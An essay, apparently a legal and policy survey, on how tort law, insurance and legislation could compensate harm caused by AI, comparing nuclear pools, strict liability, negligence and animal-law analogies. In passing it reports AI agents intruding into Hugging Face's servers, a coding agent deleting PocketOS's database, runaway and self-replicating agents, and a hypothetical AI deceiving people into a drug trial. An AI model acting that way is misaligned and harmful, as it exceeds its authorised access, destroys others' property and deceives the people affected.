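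Meanwhile, other insurers were selling cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when a chatbot or other AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment and makes costly mistakes. Another start-up, AIUC, combines insurance with an audit of the customer's AI agents. The largest developers have had more trouble finding enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was lower.

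AI may still be insurable despite these exclusions. In 2014 American insurers began excluding data breaches from general liability policies, and separate cyber insurance has since grown to roughly 15 billion dollars a year in premiums. CyberCube's highest estimate for the CrowdStrike outage was only about a tenth of that. AI insurance may develop the same way, but in the meantime a small business could deploy an AI agent without realising that its policy no longer covers damage the agent causes. Anyone harmed would then be like someone hit by an uninsured driver, but without a fund like England's to pay them.

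Insurers can also limit correlated losses themselves. A property insurer avoids covering too many houses on one stretch of coast, and an AI insurer could limit its total cover for businesses that use the same model. It would have to know which models each customer uses, but customers may not know which models are inside the software they buy.

Weil and colleagues expect the need for such cover to grow while ordinary motor insurance shrinks, because makers of driverless cars can often bear their own losses. They also say the worst AI accidents, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, may be too large to insure.

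### Would the nuclear industry's system work better?

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage from a serious reactor accident, and companies did not want to build reactors without more protection. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and initially promised public money to supplement the insurance. Congress has changed the system several times and in 2024 extended it to 2065.

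The Act now provides two layers of compensation. Each large reactor site has $500 million of insurance from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large American reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims. After a serious enough accident, operators give up most of the usual defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

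The second layer helps with rare, very large losses because nobody has to keep 16 billion dollars in reserve. Operators pay only after an accident, in instalments of at most about 25 million dollars a year for each reactor. This layer also gives each operator a reason to care how well the others run their plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up an institute to inspect its own members.

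However, the system handles one enormous accident better than many simultaneous ones. It works because the other 94 reactors are still earning money when one fails. If the same faulty part damaged 30 reactors in one month, the companies that were supposed to pay would themselves be in trouble. Whether the Act suits AI therefore depends on who joins the pool and how likely their accidents are to happen together.

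A pool of businesses that deploy the same model would be nearly useless, because a fault in the model would hit most of its members together. A pool of developers makes more sense. If one developer's model fails in 50,000 businesses, those businesses suffer losses together, but the other developers may be unharmed and able to contribute. Suppose eight developers each promise up to 2 billion dollars. If one caused a 10-billion-dollar loss, went bankrupt and paid nothing, the other seven could still cover it, because they would owe up to 14 billion. The pool would fail if all eight had the same weakness, which is quite possible, since researchers have found that a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

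Eight developers are also far fewer than 95 reactors, so each would have to promise much more. Membership would also be harder to define, because anyone with enough computers can run a published AI model without the licence that a large reactor needs in the United States, and the model's developer may be abroad or no longer exist.

Copying the liability cap is harder to justify. It lets operators and their insurers plan for a known maximum, but victims or taxpayers bear any losses above it, so operators have less incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including the clean-up of the plant, at more than 20 trillion yen, or well over 100 billion dollars. The American limit would cover only a small part of that. A legislature could require developers to contribute to a pool without capping what the company at fault owes.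 That company would then have a strong reason to be careful, at least up to the amount it could pay.

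## Proposals for strict liability for advanced AI, and the defence of ordinary negligence

Car crashes killed about 36,600 Americans in 2025, yet American courts do not class driving as abnormally dangerous. They do class blasting with dynamite that way, although it kills hardly anyone. A blaster is therefore strictly liable and pays for damage however careful the work was, while a driver pays only for damage caused by carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, to dynamite and to a neighbour's pet tiger. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reports that strict liability for AI was winning support by October 2026, after a year of incidents with runaway agents.

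### Why the law treats drivers and blasters differently

The usual test comes from section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, another summary of American law that judges often follow. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and is not in common usage. Whoever carries on such an activity must pay for the kind of physical harm that makes it abnormally dangerous.

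Driving plainly fails the common usage condition. It may also fail the other condition, because most fatal crashes involve somebody's carelessness, and the risk would be much smaller if everyone drove well.

The best-known justification for exempting a dangerous activity from strict liability because many people do it comes from the legal scholar George Fletcher's 1972 article, *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*. If a small plane crashes into a house, Fletcher thought, the pilot should pay regardless of fault, because the householder puts pilots in no similar danger. If two planes collide, only carelessness should matter, because each pilot had exposed the other to about the same risk. Motorists are like the two pilots because they also impose the risk on one another.

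Fletcher's argument for strict liability fits the training of frontier models well, because a few companies such as OpenAI create risks for people who pose no comparable danger to them, including a farmer who has never used a chatbot. But the argument may extend strict liability too widely, since any large factory also endangers its neighbours more than they endanger it. The argument fits everyday use of AI less well. A shop that lets an AI agent answer its email creates a small risk for its customers, much like the risks their agents create for the shop.

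Section 20 is harder to apply to training because experts disagree about how much danger remains when a developer is careful. Renee Henson's 2024 article *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* supports strict liability partly because AI's creators admit that they do not know what it can do. Their admission shows that the risk is uncertain, which does not necessarily make it highly significant.

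Whether frontier AI is in common usage is also debatable. Very few companies have the computers to train a frontier model, so the activity looks uncommon. However, the *Restatement*'s commentary treats electricity supply as common even where one company runs all the wires, because the wires reach nearly every building. A court could reason the same way about a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

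Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* points out a further obstacle. Courts have generally applied this kind of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, such as gun dealers. A developer whose customer uses a model to attack a power station looks more like a dealer. OpenAI ran its own agents in the Hugging Face intrusion, so it looks more like a user, such as a company blasting with explosives. But section 20 covers only physical harm, so Hugging Face would still struggle to recover the cost of its clean-up.

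A legislature could avoid these doubts by declaring frontier AI abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers a model bill that does so, but only when an AI model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a billion dollars of property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would bear this new liability, deployers and users would be exempt from it, and contracts that pass the cost to customers would be void.

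The bill counts harm "per event or over any 12-month period", so it could be broader than it looks. Cars made by any one of the largest manufacturers are involved in more than 100 deaths a year. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might also reach that number through separate accidents, none of them a catastrophe on its own.

### Weil's price for a disaster nobody could pay for

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, starts from the same economic reasoning as Shavell's example of the careful driver, who takes a trip because other people bear part of the risk. An AI developer keeps the profit from a new model, while strangers bear much of the risk. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm. Weil also expects it to encourage safety research more than negligence does, because negligence requires only known precautions.

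But a company cannot compensate anyone for a disaster that bankrupts it, let alone one that ends the legal system. Weil would therefore have courts charge for the risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

Suppose releasing an AI agent carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million, none of which the company will ever pay. There is also a 1 percent chance that the same weakness causes a smaller accident with $5 million of damage. To make the company expect to pay $100 million, the court must award $100 million ÷ 0.01, or $10 billion, when the smaller accident happens.

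The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives each victim

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA).

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, here $100 million. CP is the victim's own loss, $5 million. CT is the total compensable harm that the company should have expected, which is 1 percent of $5 million, or $50,000. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the accident is related to the disaster. E is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the accident would also halve the risk of the disaster, and 0.2 if they would cut the risk of the disaster by only 10 percent. With only one kind of accident, the fraction is 1 and S is again $10 billion.

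Weil defines CT inconsistently, first as expected harm and then, when he describes estimating it, as the harm the system has actually done. If the $5 million of actual harm is used in the formula, the award falls to $100 million. The company then has a 1 percent chance of paying $100 million, so it faces only a hundredth of the risk it created.

His best-known example has the same problem. An AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so Weil awards 0.2 percent of that amount, which is $2 billion, or $20 million per person. That total is right only if an accident like this one was certain to happen. If its chance was 10 percent, by his own reasoning the total should be $20 billion.

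The proposal also depends on small accidents coming before large ones. Weil concedes that it works badly if developers expect few such warnings. A company might also work hard to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a large one less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in a discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never occurred. If one expert says the chance was 1 in 10,000 and another says 1 in a million, the award in the first example is either $10 billion or $100 million. Weil replies that regulators need the same estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury knows more because it has seen how the system failed. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he adds that inaccurate jury estimates are acceptable as long as they are not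 biased in one direction. The reply is only partly convincing, because a court has to set a specific sum, while a regulator can require a second round of tests without deciding whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

### What the Constitution allows

A plaintiff must usually prove malice or recklessness to win punitive damages, and the *Benavides* jury made such a finding against Tesla. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement for AI, but punitive awards would still be subject to the limits that the US Supreme Court has drawn from the constitutional guarantee of due process.

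In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. An award of $10 billion on top of $5 million in compensation would be 2,000 times as large. At nine times, the court could award $45 million, and the company would expect to pay $450,000 in punitive damages for creating a $100 million risk.

Weil is right that some decisions have allowed much higher ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the other company millions. That sounds like Weil's near miss, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that potential harm counts only if it threatened the plaintiff. A jury therefore could not punish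 a company for the risk it posed to nearly all the potential victims of a trillion-dollar disaster, because they would be outside the lawsuit.

A legislature might do better by making the company pay the state a penalty, which would resemble a tax on near misses more than a lawsuit. The Constitution forbids excessive fines, but the Supreme Court has set no fixed ratio for them.

### When the company cannot pay

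Weil told AXRP that liability insurance tends to be capped at about $10 billion. At the $10 million per life that American regulators use, that covers about 1,000 deaths. He would like legislatures to require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. If no insurer would sell the cover and investors would not put up the money, the company could not release the model. The requirement would be close to a licence issued by an insurer. Some insurers are now excluding AI from ordinary policies, and they might refuse nearly everyone.

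Ramakrishnan, a Yale Law School professor, argues in a 2026 article that negligence gives a company near bankruptcy a better reason to be careful. Under strict liability, a company that would lose everything in a $1 trillion disaster loses no more in a $5 trillion one. Under negligence, extra care might persuade a jury that the company owes nothing, so its lawyers can argue for spending money on that care.

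He illustrates this with a company worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose between three safety programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected damage to everyone | Company's expected loss of its $5 billion | Company's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
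| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is much better for everyone else. Negligence improves the outcome if a court treats the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the company can then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than $60 million.

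But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, because an extra $150 million removes $800 million of expected damage. If the court insists on that programme, the company has to choose between $200 million with no liability and $60 million with some, so it goes back to the basic programme. On Ramakrishnan's figures, then, negligence works only if courts require less care than the Hand formula does.

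Compulsory insurance would help as much. Suppose the company must also buy $10 billion of cover, at a premium that matches its risk. Then $15 billion is at stake, and the total costs under strict liability become $160 million, $125 million and $215 million. The company picks the advanced programme without a court having to decide what reasonable care is. Neither rule leads the company to choose the comprehensive programme, which is a good reason for a regulator to require it.

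Another way to raise the amount at stake is to make developers cover one another's unpaid damages, as nuclear operators do through their pool. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a version in which riskier companies pay a larger share, with risk estimated from figures such as computing power and AI revenue. But computing power is a poor measure of how careful a company is.

### The benefits that strict liability ignores

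Ramakrishnan's best argument is about useful services that earn the developer little. Suppose a chatbot's answers about drug doses are worth $5 million a year to the public and earn the developer $1 million, while people who misuse them suffer $2 million of harm. The answers do more good than harm, but a developer that had to pay the $2 million would stop giving them. Under negligence, it could take sensible precautions and keep answering.

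An English court took the opposite view of a road vehicle in *Powell v Fall* (1880). Sparks from a steam traction engine had set fire to a haystack, and the court reasoned that a machine that cannot earn enough to pay for the damage it causes ought to be suppressed. That principle would have been a heavy burden on early motoring, as it would be on chatbots.

Weil would have the developer pay for the harm and the government subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about whether to answer questions about drug doses, because it would receive the subsidy anyway and still save money by refusing. The government would have to pay for particular kinds of answers, and nobody knows how to run such a scheme. He seems right about that, but the objection has less force against a law limited to catastrophes, since few ordinary answers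 could cause one.

He also doubts that legislators could limit the rule to dangerous abilities. Attacking a power grid is clearly dangerous, but finding flaws in complicated software is useful to attackers and defenders alike. Once many models can find such flaws, releasing another might help defenders more than attackers. The Future of Life Institute's bill partly avoids this problem because it considers how much harm occurs, but its threshold of 10^26 calculations will become outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

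The effect of strict liability on open models is hard to predict. Kahn warns that it could curtail them. Ramakrishnan thinks it could encourage them, because harm is harder to trace to an open model. A developer that runs its model on its own servers keeps logs that help victims prove which model an attacker used, but an attacker with a private copy leaves no such record. A developer would publish less if it expected harm to be traced to its models, but might publish more if it didn't. The model bill makes developers liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by models they publish, but victims would still have to show which model was involved.

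### Can a careful developer be negligent for releasing a model at all?

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about what negligence law can do now. Weil says courts ask only whether a company took the right precautions, not whether it should have built or released the system. If nobody knows how to prevent a failure, the victims get nothing. Driving law has the same gap, since courts don't ask whether a trip was worth making.

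Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law allows courts to ask whether someone should have undertaken an activity at all, and that they don't ask this about everyday driving because society accepts it. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take. He thinks a jury would have little sympathy for a developer that released a dangerous model and then argued that nobody could have predicted what it would do.

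His legal argument is stronger, but *Lance* helps victims less than it may seem to. Drugs that are too dangerous for anyone are rare, and a frontier model will nearly always have great benefits to weigh against its risks. A jury could decide that releasing it was reasonable and leave the people it injured to bear their own losses. The two scholars disagree about whether that result is fair, and Fletcher would probably side with Weil.

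Causation is also hard to prove. A victim who shows that the developer skipped a test must also show that the test would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when nobody can trace why a model acted as it did. Courts have dealt with similar gaps in proof. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after taking twice the maximum dose of a drug on a government hospital's instructions. Her lawyers could not prove directly that the extra dose, rather than the drug itself, was to blame. The court still ruled for her side, reasoning that an overdose is wrongful because it makes such illnesses more likely.

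Ramakrishnan would change negligence law in two ways. First, if a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the jury could find the developer careless without further proof. A bolder version of this change would make the developer prove that it took care. Second, he would extend the developer's duty to some purely financial and emotional harm, if the model did something that would be a serious wrong in a person. This could matter a great deal to Hugging Face.

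With these changes, the two sides disagree fairly little about obvious malfunctions but still disagree widely about criminal misuse. Ramakrishnan does not think any liability rule is enough, partly because the fear of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating their own products. He wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers before harm occurs. Weil would use regulation mainly to fill the gaps that liability leaves.

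### Does AI need its own rule?

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes applying strict liability to all harm caused by AI, partly because an AI-controlled treadmill is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. Henderson argues that negligence and product liability have worked for new machines before, and that legislatures can write special rules for activities that threaten catastrophe. Henderson also finds no theory of tort law that would justify a different rule for AI than for people who cause the same injury.

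The treadmill is a good reason to reject a rule for everything called AI, but Weil's proposal and the model bill are narrower. Henderson also supports special laws on catastrophic risks, which could include a bill like the Future of Life Institute's.

The objection to having two systems is more serious. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi might receive compensation when one hit by an equally blameless human driver would not. *Just Strict Liability* defends this difference as a matter of justice between people. It argues that a company that replaces human attention with a machine gives up the ability to care for others as a person would, and so owes compensation even when the replacement was reasonable. That could explain why people react so strongly to robotaxi accidents, but an injured pedestrian might reasonably prefer a machine that brakes sooner to a driver who cares. Germany avoids the problem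 by making vehicle keepers liable whether a person or software is driving.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that lawmakers should mostly leave technology to general law. He writes that new inventions, from the printing press to the elevator, have led to wonder, then fear, then legislation. In his view, legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, agencies are slow to update their rules, and large companies shape those rules to suit themselves. He argues that judges make smaller mistakes because they decide one case at a time.

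This is a sensible warning about any law written for the models of 2026. But strict liability for dangerous activities is also old, general law, so a judge who applied section 20 to AI would be following Dickinson's advice. Cars are also an awkward precedent for him. Courts adapted negligence to the car impressively, but legislatures had to make drivers carry insurance and stop carmakers from choosing their own minimum standards. An old, general rule against compensating financial loss is also part of the reason Hugging Face might recover nothing.

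### Employees and dogs

Some scholars think the car is the wrong comparison. In a 2020 article, *AI Entities as AI Agents*, the legal scholar Anat Lior compared AI to an employee. Lior would make the people or companies behind an AI system liable for what it does, much as employers are liable for their staff. As in *Limpus*, a business could not escape liability by pointing to the instructions it gave.

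An agent that chooses its own steps is more like an employee than a car. The employee comparison also gives courts a human standard for judging what the agent did. Its main weakness is that it can be hard to decide who the employer is. When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, the most likely employer was PocketOS, which was also the victim. Anthropic looked more like an agency that supplies the same temporary worker to many businesses at once. Courts have rules for borrowed workers, but these depend largely on who controlled the work, and in the PocketOS case it isn't obvious that anyone did.

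Ramakrishnan rejects holding a developer automatically liable for its model's "torts", though he keeps part of the comparison. He would ask whether the model did something that would be wrongful if a person did it, and then whether the developer was careless in letting it happen.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a scheme by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard, who compare AI systems to dogs rather than cars. The scheme, drawn from medieval English animal law, sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held responsible for them.

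| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody clearly does |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: AI that drives a car or ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents by themselves |

The scheme compares AI agents to animals. Owners are liable for both Pomeranians and pit bulls, though pit bulls are regulated more closely. Foxes and wolves have no owners, and medieval communities tolerated foxes but killed wolves. The scheme shows that no one is liable when there is no owner. The car comparison hides this problem because nearly every car has a number plate that identifies its owner. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were more like an escaped pit bull, since everyone soon knew whose they were, although Farrar presents them as one version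 of the wolf.

Under the traditional rule in England and America, dog owners were strictly liable only if they knew, or in some versions should have known, that their dog was unusually dangerous, which usually meant that it had bitten or tried to bite someone before. Most American states have since made owners liable for a first bite in at least some circumstances. The older rule would suit AI agents quite well. A developer would be liable for a surprising failure only if it had been careless, but once it knew about the failure, it would be strictly liable for any repetition by any copy of the model. But owners could protect themselves by not looking too closely at what their agents do.

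Lawyers once compared cars to dangerous animals too. In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), a Georgia court refused to class cars with ferocious animals, reasoning that the danger came from the people who drove them and that a car is usually harmless until a person gets involved. That was a fair description of a car in 1907, but it doesn't fit an AI agent that gains access to someone else's servers on its own.

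### American bills in 2025 and 2026

American legislators have mostly stayed close to negligence and product liability. No state or federal law appears to make developers strictly liable for catastrophes caused by frontier models.

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate, 2025) | Lets people sue AI developers under product liability principles | Apparently not passed |
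| RISE Act (US Senate, 2025) | Protects developers from some suits over tools for professionals, if they publish technical details | Apparently not passed |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (federal proposal, 2026) | Requires developers to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users | Apparently not passed |
| Senate Bill 358 (Rhode Island, 2025) | Makes developers liable to people other than users, for conduct that would be wrongful in a person | Apparently not passed |
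| Assembly Bill 316 (California, 2025) | Stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously | Law |
| Senate Bill 243 (California, 2025) | Lets people injured by breaches of its rules on companion chatbots sue | Law |

The AI LEAD Act would largely settle whether an AI system is a product. That would help a patient whose AI-managed prescription was wrong, but it would do less for Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never put its test agents on the market.

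The RISE Act treats a doctor or lawyer who uses AI much like a driver who must keep watching the road. If the developer has explained what the tool can and cannot do, the professional is responsible for relying on it. That is reasonable for a lawyer who checks one contract, but less so when the AI works much faster than the professional.

Ramakrishnan's summary shows that the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act's duty of care concerns harm to users and that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it. A traffic law written that way would protect passengers but not pedestrians. The Rhode Island bill covered harm to non-users instead, and its test resembles Britain's definition of a traffic infraction.

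California's Assembly Bill 316 is the most general of the measures that passed, but it changes less than its wording suggests. A company can no longer defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm on its own. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. The victim still has to prove negligence or a defect.

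### Europe's new product law

The European Union has gone further, although not as far as Weil proposes. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers AI software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that anyone was careless. If the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, the court presumes that it was defective, a rule close to the one Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence. The court may also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

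In most circumstances, developers can still escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may limit this defence. It could protect developers in the cases that worry Weil, where a model does something nobody knew how to predict. However, they remain responsible for defects that come from software updates under their control, even if the product was safe when it first went on sale.

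The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. However, a manufacturer that puts such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which covered claims based on fault and would have helped businesses too. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. If an AI agent breaks into a European company's servers,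 the company will therefore have to sue under national law, and will usually have to prove that somebody was careless.
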